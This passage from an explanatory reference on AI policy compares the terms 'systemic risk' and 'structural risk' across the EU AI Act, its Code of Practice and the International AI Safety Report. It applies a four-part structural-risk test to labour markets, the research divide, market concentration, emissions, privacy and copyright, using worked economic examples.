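Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as models improve. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, for example from a developer to the companies that build products on its model.

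The International AI Safety Report uses "systemic risk" for risks that go beyond what individual models can do, whereas the EU AI Act requires a systemic risk to come from the capabilities of the most capable models.

The report described the EU term as a label for high-impact models, chosen by criteria such as training compute and the number of users. Strictly speaking, those criteria determine which models fall under the rules, and the systemic risks are the dangers that the models' providers then have to assess. In March 2025, Benifei and other lawmakers who had negotiated the Act complained in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei, 2025) that the drafters of the EU's own Code of Practice had also confused the two.

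The final version of the Code came out on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), specifies four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or more destructive
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure
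- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

None of these is on the International AI Safety Report's list of systemic risks.

The lists overlap slightly, because companies that sign the Code must also look for other systemic risks and consider examples such as privacy, the environment, economic security and concentration of power. Copyright is not among the examples but has its own chapter, which applies to all providers of general-purpose models, not just providers of the most advanced ones.

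The Code also lists features that contribute to making a risk systemic. The risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach, can happen fast, can set off chain reactions, and is hard to reverse. A small number of actors or events can also trigger it, with disproportionately large effects. This description fits a terrorist with a pathogen very well but a gradual fall in wages badly. The chain reactions carry over from the finance meaning. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, likewise mentions a single event whose effects spread to "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

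Throughout the chapter, each systemic risk is some company's responsibility. Under the heading "systemic risk ownership", the copy of the Code on artificialintelligenceact.eu has companies make particular senior executives, such as the head of research, responsible for managing these risks. A company whose model is involved in a serious incident must send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and set out the chain of events. Nobody could file such a report about an arms race, because it has no single owner and may involve no incident until it is too late.

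CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's procedure as a cycle in which the provider identifies risks, analyses them and reduces them until they are acceptable. This procedure works best for risks that one company can reduce by itself, most of which are not structural under the one-agent test.

The Code is voluntary, but the Act is binding. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the Act's rules on general-purpose models would apply from 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office could enforce them from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones. On that schedule, the Office can currently enforce the rules only for new models.

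### Taxonomies that cover nearly everything

Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Carina Prunkl, one of his co-authors, later co-wrote the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Uuk and colleagues formally adopted the EU definition for their taxonomy, but in practice they took systemic risk to mean any large-scale threat to a society or an economy, and largely dropped the link to the most advanced models.

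The team built the taxonomy by searching three academic databases for phrases that pair AI with large-scale harm. The search returned 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers screened these independently and kept 112, and a closer check left 86. The team then quickly reviewed those 86 and drew up 13 categories of risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security, and warfare.

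A second list has 50 sources of these risks, including "algorithmic monoculture" (the problem of the ten banks with one model), energy-intensive computing, terrorists' access to AI and "dangerous development races".

The taxonomy is broad partly because its search phrases included "structural risk", "systemic risk", "existential risk" and "societal impact", and a document that used any of them could qualify. Because the search pooled "structural" and "systemic" from the start, the taxonomy can't show whether researchers mean different things by them. The search also excluded blogs, websites and magazines, a rule that would probably have kept out both Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article on Lawfare and *Clarifications*, the two main statements of the structural idea.

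Uuk and colleagues acknowledge most of the weaknesses. Many of the documents had not been peer reviewed, and the team chose search terms informally and recorded what academics had written without judging whether it was plausible. The result is a good overview of what academics worry about, but it would be unfair to use it as a theory of how the harms come about.

Still, their conclusion somewhat resembles the idea of structural risk. They found that systemic risks, like climate change, rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually. The Code describes nearly the opposite, a sudden event with a few triggers. For the general claim that AI can cause such problems, they cite several works, including a 2021 submission to the European Commission by Sam Clarke, Jess Whittlestone and others at Cambridge. Clarke and Whittlestone also wrote *Clarifications*, so at least some people used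 both vocabularies.

Work that starts from the broad meaning can end up closer to the EU's when it turns to mitigations. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey on 27 possible measures, answered by 76 experts in fields from critical infrastructure to bias. Three measures stood out: sharing reports of safety incidents and security information, outside audits of models before release, and risk assessments before release. The last two are checks on a single model, which fits the EU's meaning better than the broad one.

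### Systemic without structural, and the reverse

Suppose the ten banks share a model, and the supplier installs a faulty update that stops them all from making payments. This is a systemic risk in the finance sense, and also in the International AI Safety Report's sense because the shared model is a single point of failure. It is hardly a structural risk, because the model malfunctioned, AI had not given anyone a new reason to take risks, and the supplier could remove most of the danger by testing its updates and installing them at one bank at a time. The reasons all ten banks chose one supplier may be structural, but that is a question about market concentration, and the update would have been just as dangerous if they had chosen that supplier at random.

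A hypothetical arts fund in a small town illustrates the opposite case. AI makes it almost effortless to write an application, so artists who used to send one now send twenty. The two volunteers who read them can no longer do it carefully, and good projects lose out. Every application is honest and the AI works as intended. An artist who goes back to sending one mostly hurts their own chances, because the volunteers still have nearly as many to read. A rule that binds everyone, such as a limit of one application each, would help. The case meets all four criteria for a structural risk, but it would go unnoticed outside the town.

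The example is trivial on purpose. Whether a risk is structural depends on how the harm comes about, and a harm can come about in that way on any scale. Insecure nuclear forces are a far more serious structural risk, and whether they also count as systemic depends on whose meaning one uses:

| Risk | Finance | International AI Safety Report | EU AI Act | Uuk and colleagues | Structural? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
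| A bad update to a model that ten banks share | Yes | Yes, as a single point of failure | Doubtful, since a much weaker model could fail in the same way | Yes, under economy | No |
| A novice makes a pathogen with a model's help | No | No, it is malicious use | Yes, one of the Code's four | Yes, under warfare | No |
| AI makes nuclear forces insecure | No | Not on its list | Probably not, since narrow military AI would do most of the tracking | Yes, under security | Yes |
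| AI floods one small arts fund with applications | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The International AI Safety Report defines systemic risk by how widely a harm reaches and whether it goes beyond a single model. The definition doesn't specify how the harm arises, so each of the six risks the report lists could be structural or not, depending on the mechanism.

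## Labour markets, the global research divide and market concentration

The first three systemic risks listed in the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report are job losses, a global divide in AI research and monopolistic markets. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had regarded job losses and monopolistic markets as structural harms. If the report's third category, systemic risks, continued their idea of structural risk, it probably did so in these entries.

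The verdicts in the table are this reference's own, based on applying the four criteria for structural risk to each risk as described in the January 2025 edition. That edition covers market power and single points of failure under one heading, but the table lists them separately because they have different causes.

| Risk | Possible without misuse or malfunction? | Does AI change incentives or circumstances? | Does most of the risk survive a change by one agent? | Is the remedy collective? | Does the 2025 edition explain the incentives? |
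|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job and wage losses | Yes | Yes, replacing workers becomes cheaper, and rivals feel pressure to follow | Yes | Yes, through taxes or support for workers | In passing |
| Global research divide | Yes | Partly, it makes an old inequality more expensive to overcome | Mostly, though one company's free model can help many people | Yes, for instance through pooled computing power | Hardly |
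| Market power | Yes, though part of the feared harm is misuse | Yes, it rewards size | Yes | Yes, through competition law | Yes |
| Single points of failure | No, a shared model has to fail or come under attack | Hardly | No, the supplier could prevent most of it | Partly, through technical standards | No |

### Jobs and pay so far

The International AI Safety Report predicts that the effect on workers will depend on how fast AI improves, how widely businesses adopt it, and how demand for human work changes. It cites an estimate that AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. The estimate counts any job in which AI can do some of the tasks or help a worker do them. Such help may raise the worker's pay, so the estimate is not a forecast of job losses.

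A worker who gets more done with AI may earn more if customers want the extra output. Growth in the wider economy may increase demand for tasks that AI does not yet do, and AI may create new occupations. But AI also adds to the supply of a skill, so employers need fewer people who have it. One study found that, four months after its release, ChatGPT had cut writing jobs on an online labour platform by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report added a contrasting result from the same kind of market, a 24% rise in demand for freelance machine-learning programmers.

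The effect on workers also depends on which part of a job AI takes over. According to research that Bengio and colleagues cite, automating a job's expert tasks opens the job to more people but lowers its pay, while automating its novice tasks does the reverse. Satellite navigation is probably a familiar example of the first effect, since it lets people drive a taxi without memorising a city's streets. Estimates of how many jobs are exposed to AI don't distinguish between the two effects.

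So far, the evidence shows little change in total employment but worse outcomes for young workers. The 2026 edition reports national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and overall employment. It also reports studies in which employment fell among young workers in jobs exposed to AI but held steady or rose among older workers in those jobs. One study in Britain found that highly exposed firms had slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions.

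The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll records of ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a relative decline of 16% in the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations. In the August 2026 revision, with data up to June 2026, employment in this group was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses.

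The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. It is largest in occupations where people use AI mostly to replace human tasks. This is a little surprising, because several studies in the January 2025 edition found that less experienced workers often gained the most from AI (customer service agents became 14% more productive on average), which might have made firms want more of them.

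Brynjolfsson and his co-authors present the gap as an early sign of AI's effect, not proof of it. The gap shrinks when they control for education, partly predates generative AI, and is more pronounced in ADP's records than in national surveys.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in official survey data and did not find it. They thought the summer of 2026 might be the first in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show. But unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including people who want a job but fall outside the official definition of unemployment raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but it still showed no significant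 increase in 2026.

Both results could be right. Fairlie and Wu counted graduates without work, while the ADP study counted young people working in particular occupations. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café is not unemployed, but the ADP study would not count them among programmers.

French data fit this reading. In *Generative AI*, a post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Fewer contracts also ended, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

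The evidence on pay is more contradictory. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, drawing on records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude. They estimated that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in the occupations that use Claude most, with no detectable effect on employment. The ADP study found nearly the opposite, with firms adjusting through hiring rather than base pay.

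The ADP result deserves more weight because it rests on the payroll records of millions of people. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo Global Management, an investment firm. Their largest estimate, a 24.3% decline, is for service workers, which is odd because the January 2025 edition showed exposure peaking in jobs that pay about $90,000 a year.

#### Labour's share of income

Even if everyone keeps a job, AI could shift income from workers to the owners of companies and machines. The International AI Safety Report cites an estimate that labour's share of income fell by roughly six percentage points worldwide between 1980 and 2022, and says AI is likely to lower it further. This would widen inequality, because the top 10% of earners typically receive most of the income from capital.

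The US labour share has since reached a record low, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. On a different measure, workers' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

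Most of the fall, however, happened long before ChatGPT. Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) charts the share at 66.2% in late 1960 and mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. The share has fallen 13.4 points since 1960, but the latest figure is only about one to four points below its usual level since 2010. Generative AI can have caused only part of that recent drop. According to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026), economists disagree about the rest. Some point to weaker bargaining power, some to automation in general, and some to changes in how businesses record their income.

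Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, took a similar view in a November 2026 speech covered in Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). He said AI had displaced relatively few workers so far but that the country should prepare for "serious short-term disruptions". Job loss can do lasting damage even when it affects few people. Studies cited in the January 2025 edition found that workers who lose a job involuntarily may earn 5% to 30% less for as long as 20 years, even after they find another.

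### Why firms might automate too much

Most of the labour section in the January 2025 edition moves directly from what AI can do to how it affects workers, though it mentions incentives in two places. Bengio and colleagues expected firms to face economic pressure to adopt AI quickly if it raises productivity. They also expected competition to encourage firms to adopt AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that "competitive pressures to automate human workers could intensify" as AI gets cheaper. Neither edition explains why firms would keep adopting AI if they could see that the result would hurt them too.

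*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that because workers are also customers, a firm that replaces its workers with AI reduces spending on its own products and its rivals'. The firm keeps all the wage savings but bears only a small part of the lost sales.

Suppose ten identical firms pay a wage of 100 per task, and AI can do each task for 30. A firm saves 70 on every task it automates, minus the cost of fitting AI into its work. That cost rises steadily from zero for the easiest task to 100 for the hardest. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income through new jobs or benefits, and all workers spend half their income on what the ten firms sell. Each automated task reduces spending on the firms' products by 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35. The ten firms share this loss equally, so the one that automated the task loses only 3.5.

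A firm that considers only its own profit will automate until fitting AI to the next task costs 70 − 3.5 = 66.5, which means automating 66.5% of its tasks. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of 35 and stop when that cost reached 70 − 35 = 35, or 35% of tasks. In general, when both rates lie between zero and 100%, firms acting separately over-automate by ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, where ℓ is the spending lost per task, N is the number of firms and k is how steeply the fitting costs rise. In this example, that is 35 × 0.9 / 100 = 0.315, or 31.5 percentage points.

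The next table gives one firm's profit per task in this example, compared with a world in which nobody automates:

| | The other nine automate 35% | The other nine automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| The firm automates 35% | +6.1 | −3.8 |
| The firm automates 66.5% | +11.1 | +1.2 |

Each of the ten firms earns more by automating 66.5% of its tasks, whatever the other nine do. But when all ten do this, each gains only 1.2 instead of 6.1, and more workers lose their income. Foreseeing this doesn't help, because each firm's best choice stays the same.

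This passes the one-agent test. If one of the ten firms held back at 35%, the lost spending would shrink by only about 5%, and that firm would lose money. The remedy is also collective. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas found that voluntary agreements fail because each firm gains by breaking them. Taxes on capital income and a universal basic income don't change the incentive to automate, while retraining and giving workers shares in their firms reduce excess automation without eliminating it. In the model, only a tax on each automated task eliminates it. The tax would have to equal the loss that a firm imposes on the others, which is 31.5 per task in the example.

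The model describes what could happen, and much depends on how quickly displaced workers recover. If they all immediately found equally well-paid jobs, neither spending nor the firms' profits would be lost. Past outcomes have usually been closer to this, and the employment data of 2026 do not yet show the mass displacement that the model requires. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do cite firms that seem to be heading that way. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half its workforce of 10,000, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. But an executive who has to explain large layoffs may prefer to attribute them to AI, so such examples are weak evidence.

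Labour risk meets the four criteria even without the trap. When AI does a task more cheaply, an employer that keeps paying people to do it may lose business to one that doesn't, and the jobs may disappear anyway. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had the same mechanism in mind when they wrote about substituting capital for labour. The January 2025 edition leaves most of this mechanism implicit.

One part of its labour section is different because it describes a harm that is largely within managers' control. Some employers already use narrow AI to assign tasks and monitor staff, often without much testing, and studies find that this harms workers' well-being. An employer could spare its own staff much of this harm by testing the software properly or switching it off. As with Uber's test cars, competition may help to explain why managers don't.

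### The research divide

The International AI Safety Report attributes the global divide in AI research mainly to the price of computing power. In November 2024 a leading AI chip, Nvidia's H100, typically cost $20,000 to $30,000, and developers use thousands or tens of thousands of such chips to train a leading model. Ten thousand of them would cost $200 million to $300 million, excluding electricity and staff. The cost of training the most advanced models had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years, a total increase of roughly 250 to 6,500 times. Universities and most companies can't afford to compete, even in rich countries, and the January 2025 edition found no company in a low- or middle-income country that could cover the cost alone.

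Researchers who cannot afford to train a model often rely on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. These models come mainly from countries with strong digital infrastructure and tend to be less accurate in non-Western languages, which are scarce in the training data. Researchers in poorer countries often need partners in richer ones to get computing time or publish at leading conferences. Many students and researchers also depend on institutions in the United States or China for their careers, and skilled workers move to where the industry already is.

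The edition's main statistic, that US developers made 56% of the notable models of 2023, is now fairly old. It was also never a good measure of the global research divide, because it does not show whether the other 44% came from China, France or Kenya. If the US share fell because Chinese companies released more models, Kenya would be no closer to making its own.

Kenya might still gain as a user. In a note written after the rest of the edition, Bengio cited R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as a sign that researchers were reducing the cost of advanced AI. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so a university in Nairobi could download the model, then study and adapt it without paying to train one. Nobody could take that copy back, but the university still wouldn't have the chips to train a comparable model, and it would depend on DeepSeek to publish the next one.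 Chinese open-weight models therefore widen access and give researchers a choice of supplier, but leave most of the gap in research capacity.

The 2026 edition has no section on the research divide, but its labour section contains newer figures on who uses AI. More than half of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore use it, compared with under 10% in many lower-income economies. These estimates are rough because they come largely from Windows users, adjusted for phones and computer ownership. Bengio and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. They warn that companies may stop sending service work abroad if AI can do it more cheaply at home. This divide in use probably matters more for most people's incomes than where developers train the models.

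An unequal outcome is not necessarily a structural risk. AI has changed circumstances by making it more expensive to take part in research, but much of the inequality existed before. The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that the AI divide is hard to separate from the older digital divide. For the most part, it describes who has chips, money and degree programmes, and does not identify anyone whom AI pushes into a harmful choice.

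The International AI Safety Report contains two better candidates for structural risk. In one, each researcher who emigrates leaves a department slightly weaker, which gives the next researcher more reason to go. Each makes a sensible decision, and persuading one to stay would barely slow the process.

The other candidate for a structural risk is "ghost work", the hidden labour of people who label and clean AI training data. Many of these workers have unstable contracts and heavy workloads, and some have to look at graphic material that can cause lasting trauma. The platforms that employ them move from country to country in search of cheaper labour, so a government that insisted on better conditions might lose the work to another country. A standard that bound all the likely host countries would remove that threat. The edition mentions the search for cheaper labour only in passing, but it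 is a much clearer case of structural risk than the research divide as a whole.

The one-agent test gives a mixed result for the wider divide. Microsoft had announced a $1 billion initiative in Kenya that included a data centre campus, but Bengio and his colleagues doubted that such projects would narrow the divide much. But one company can help thousands of researchers at once by publishing a good model. The remedies that would go further, such as computing centres funded jointly by several countries, are collective. There was little evidence that they would work, and a new centre might stand idle without enough skilled staff.

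### Market power

The January 2025 edition explains the incentives that lead to market concentration. Developing a leading model costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs little. By one estimate, Google spent about $191 million on computing to train Gemini Ultra, which comes to $191 per user with a million users and $1.91 with 100 million. A smaller company with an equally good model has to charge more or accept lower profits.

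User data adds a second advantage. A popular model generates more data about how people use it, which the developer can use to improve the model and attract more users. Large technology companies also own data from their older platforms that newcomers can't easily buy. Bengio et al. pointed out that even public support for small firms can backfire, because those that succeed become attractive purchases for large firms.

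This is a fuller version of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument about increasing returns to scale. Customers choose the better or cheaper product, founders sell their companies when the price is good, and the market becomes concentrated without anyone acting maliciously or any system malfunctioning. If one large company decided to stop growing, its customers would mostly move to another. Changing this requires competition law or some other rule that binds the whole industry.

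The argument from scale has become less certain, though, because it depends on each query costing little. In his note at the front of the same edition, Bengio observed that newer models often use more computing power for each problem, which makes them more expensive to use. Suppose one company has 10 million users, another has 100 million, and each spent $191 million on training. If serving a user costs $1 a year, the smaller company's average cost per user is about seven times as high ($20.10 against $2.91). If serving a user costs $100, its average cost is only 17% higher. Training has also become more expensive, which strengthens the argument, and it is unclear which change matters more.

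The edition's figure for concentration has a different weakness. It reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled 67% of cloud computing in 2024, but that covers the whole cloud market, including storage of company records and family photographs. Many AI developers probably have to rent from one of these three companies, but the figure is little help in judging how many developers compete to sell models.

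IANS's *US* (2026) reports Barr's view that competition among AI companies was still fairly strong in late 2026 and had kept access relatively broad. Barr thought that AI might become a cheap commodity that would benefit small businesses, or that a few winning companies might capture most of the returns, further reducing labour's share of income. He did not predict which would happen. His remarks concern access to AI more than control over it. A handful of companies can compete hard on price and still make nearly all the important decisions about how to develop the technology.

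Strong competition might also make the labour problem worse. If rivalry among AI suppliers cut the price of an automated task from 30 to 10 in the example of the ten firms, each firm would automate 86.5% of its tasks instead of 66.5%. The excess over the joint optimum would remain 31.5 points, but more people would lose their jobs. In the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a single firm with no competitors would not automate too much, because it would bear the whole loss of sales itself. A policy against market power could therefore increase the pressure on jobs, although this hardly justifies monopoly, which has many other drawbacks.

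The January 2025 edition is vaguer about what harm market power would do. It says that a few companies' decisions could affect all of society, which raises questions about how to govern them. It also says that companies or governments might use dominant AI systems for manipulation and censorship. Structural pressures may give them the power to do this, but using it to manipulate or censor people would be misuse.

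### Single points of failure

The International AI Safety Report also warns that market concentration could lead to failures across several industries at once. A few dominant models may support decisions in finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, so a flaw in one model could affect all of these industries. Attackers could also exploit a security flaw in a widely used model to reach many banks and government agencies.

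Market power and shared failure often occur together, but either can exist without the other. A monopolist could charge ten banks high prices for ten separately built models, and a fault in one model would still leave nine banks working. Conversely, ten small competing suppliers might all build on the same free open-weight model. None would have much market power, but a flaw in that model could affect every customer. Breaking up a dominant supplier therefore prevents shared failures only if its successors build models that really differ.

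EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) describes a European Central Bank paper of 18 November on financial firms' reliance on a small group of AI providers. Banks and asset managers use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management. The paper found that they could face shared risks even when they use the technology for different tasks, so counting how many banks use AI for lending, for example, would underestimate their exposure to the same fault.

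Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of contacts in the US Federal Reserve's November 2026 survey on financial stability named AI as a salient risk. The worries it lists are cyberattacks, complicated financing for AI projects, and a fall in share prices if AI companies' earnings slow. Only the first is close to what Bengio and his co-writers described, so the survey supports their account less than the 87% figure suggests.

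A single point of failure, as the January 2025 edition presents it, is hardly a structural risk, and the same is true of the faulty update that stopped the ten banks. The edition discusses remedies such as technical standards, audits and reporting requirements, most of which aim to make individual models less likely to fail. It also notes that there was no established method for predicting how failures would spread through society, so it is hard to know how much protection these measures would give.

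Barr raised two related dangers that fit the structural idea much better, and both can arise even when the models work as intended. One is herding by traders who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data, as EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports. Suppose these models all interpret bad news correctly and recommend selling. Each trader does better by selling before the others, and one who ignores the advice will probably just lose money. But together the traders may push prices far below what the news justified.

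The other danger is a faster bank run, since AI agents could speed up withdrawals, as Barr warned. An agent that quickly moves a customer's savings out of a shaky bank is doing what the customer wants, but if enough agents do this, even a sound bank can run out of cash before its managers or regulators can react. One depositor can't prevent this by waiting, and the usual remedies for panics are collective, such as deposit insurance and temporary halts to trading.

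## Environment, privacy and copyright

The other three systemic risks on the January 2025 list concern the environment, privacy and copyright. They are harder to fit to the view that systemic and structural risk are the same thing, because each heading covers several harms with different causes. A stranger may get someone's medical record because a model malfunctions, because a criminal looks for it, or because a company finds it profitable to sell. Only the last cause is likely to be structural, so it makes sense to apply the four criteria to each harm separately.

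### Emissions and the rebound effect

AI's effect on the climate is an externality, meaning harm that falls mostly on people who didn't cause it. Suppose a company earns 10 cents from an AI task that costs it 8 cents in electricity and chips, while the emissions do 3 cents of damage spread across the world. The company makes 2 cents, so it runs the task, although the world as a whole loses 1 cent. If the company refused, it would lose its 2 cents and avoid almost none of the damage itself. The damage occurs even though nobody has misused the AI and it works as intended.

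The International AI Safety Report estimated in January 2025 that AI caused between 0.1% and 0.28% of the world's energy-related greenhouse gas emissions. It multiplied the share of those emissions that came from data centres and data networks, about 1%, by AI's share of the energy used in data centres, 10–28%. The result was probably too high even then, because it assumes that AI also accounted for 10–28% of the energy used by the networks, which was about as much as the data centres used.

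According to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 analysis from the International Energy Agency (IEA), data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030, roughly 3% of world demand. Their use grew by 17% in 2025, while total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. The IEA expects their use to triple by 2030, which is growth of about 25% a year, so it assumes that the growth rate will halve. There is some reason to expect this slowdown, since chips, grid connections and equipment are all scarce. If growth stayed at 50% a year, their use would rise more than sevenfold by 2030.

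Data centres' electricity use still causes only a small share of global emissions. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) gives an IEA estimate of 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or about 0.4% of the total. The IEA now expects about 350 million tonnes in 2035, up from the 300 million it projected in 2025. These figures include data centres that stream films and store email, so they are only a rough upper limit on AI's emissions.

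Engineers keep making AI more efficient, but this doesn't necessarily reduce its energy use. Tasks that need less electricity become cheaper, so people run more of them. Economists call this the rebound effect. For example, a car that goes 25% further on a litre needs 20% less fuel for the same trips. If the owner responds to the lower cost by driving 10% more, the saving shrinks to 12%, and if the owner drives more than 25% further, the car burns more fuel than before.

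AI seems to be past that point. The IEA finds that the energy needed per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before. If all that electricity had gone to the same kinds of task as before, people would have run about 15 times as many. The major providers reported only three times as many users, so much of the growth probably came from tasks that use more energy. Making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

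These figures fit a large rebound effect but don't prove one. Models also became more capable, which would have attracted users anyway, and part of the electricity went into training. Efficiency has kept up with demand before. Bengio et al. note that internet traffic grew more than tenfold between 2010 and 2020 while data centres' electricity use rose by only 6%. But for AI training, they found that energy per unit of computation was falling by 26% a year while the computation developers used was growing about fourfold a year, so the energy used for training would roughly triple annually (4 × 0.74 ≈ 3).

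The emissions pass the one-agent test easily. Meta put the emissions from training its Llama 3 models at 11,380 tonnes, about as much as 2,708 petrol cars produce in a year. Google reported 14.3 million tonnes for 2023, up 48% from 2019 despite what it called considerable efforts on carbon-free energy. Even if all of Google's emissions came from data centres, they would be under a tenth of the IEA's figure for data centres. If Google shut its data centres, most of its customers would go elsewhere. A carbon price would apply to every company, as would the tradable energy budgets that Bengio et al. mention.

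The emissions are a weaker fit for the second criterion, which is whether AI changes people's incentives. Power companies burned coal without paying for the damage long before AI, so AI mainly adds a profitable new use of electricity to an old problem. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mentioned climate change only as an example of harm that nobody intends, and they hoped AI would help the environment by making energy systems more efficient. The IEA estimates that proven uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, nearly four times as much as it expects data centres to consume in 2030, but many energy companies lack the skills to adopt these uses.

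Local environmental harm needs to be assessed separately from global harm. Data centres consumed over 20% of Ireland's electricity in 2023, and communities in Johor, Malaysia, protested in February 2026 about how much water AI infrastructure uses, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Where one data centre depletes a district's water, its operator can remove most of the harm by cooling the machines differently, so the risk fails the one-agent test. The risk may pass in a hub with many operators, such as Johor. But recycling the water takes extra energy, so an operator that reduces the local harm this way may slightly increase the global harm.

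### Three ways to lose privacy

The International AI Safety Report divides privacy risks into those from training, from use and from intentional harm. The first two mostly involve leaks. A model may memorise part of its training data, and users can sometimes get it to reproduce whole passages, including personal details. Systems can also leak private information during use. For instance, an AI medical assistant may look up a patient's records and then search the web for relevant research, and the risk of a leak rises whenever data leaves the device. Because these leaks are unintentional, they are malfunctions. Developers can prevent many of them, for example by training only on anonymised records.

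Privacy risks from intentional harm are misuse risks. Someone can use AI to identify a stranger from a photograph, or to link anonymous accounts by their writing style. Redacting names from a text gives limited protection, because a model can often still infer drug habits or sexual preferences from what remains. Many people could invade privacy in these ways but, as with telephone scams, their number doesn't make the risk structural.

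The 2019 article describes a different mechanism, in which AI makes personal data cheaper to collect and easier to profit from, and ordinary companies respond. Suppose half of all customers cost an insurer 80 a year and the other half cost 120. Ten insurers can't tell the two groups apart, so each charges everyone 100. A customer's posts and purchases would reveal the difference, but paying someone to read them costs 50 and identifying a low-cost customer is worth at most 20, so no insurer does it.

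Then AI cuts the cost of reading to 1. Nine insurers start reading, and competition drives their prices to about 81 for customers who are cheap to insure and 121 for those who are expensive. The tenth insurer respects its customers' privacy and still charges everyone 100. Its cheap customers leave, expensive ones join, and it loses 20 on each expensive customer.

No data has leaked, and nobody has broken in. The average customer pays 101 instead of 100, and the customers of every insurer except the tenth have lost some privacy. The tenth insurer can't avoid using the data for long, but a law against using such data would stop all ten and save them the cost of reading it. The example meets all four criteria. Many countries already restrict what insurers may use, so the example shows how the pressure works, not how common it is.

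The January 2025 edition mentions this mechanism in only a few places. It notes that many developers train on public web pages without the knowledge of the people described there, including some whose friends posted the information. It lists mass surveillance among the subjects that need more research. It also raises another structural possibility in a single sentence, that websites may one day need to distinguish people from AI, which could lead to mass identification. A site that didn't ask for identification might fill up with bots, so each site would have good reason to ask, and online anonymity could disappear even if no site wanted that.

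Most of the privacy section concerns leaks and hostile inference instead, and the methods it refers readers to are mainly technical. By January 2025 no major AI vendor had reported a high-profile leak of user data. The International AI Safety Report treats this as meaningful because most jurisdictions require companies to disclose breaches. But a company that lawfully buys and analyses personal data has no breach to disclose, so the lack of reported leaks offers some reassurance about malfunctions but almost none about the mechanism described in 2019.

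### Lawsuits and locked websites

The copyright section also combines separate problems, one of which is infringement. A developer may copy protected works to train a model, or the model may reproduce passages from them, as some models can with the Harry Potter books. A court can settle these disputes between a copyright owner and a company by deciding whether the copying was lawful and who owes what.

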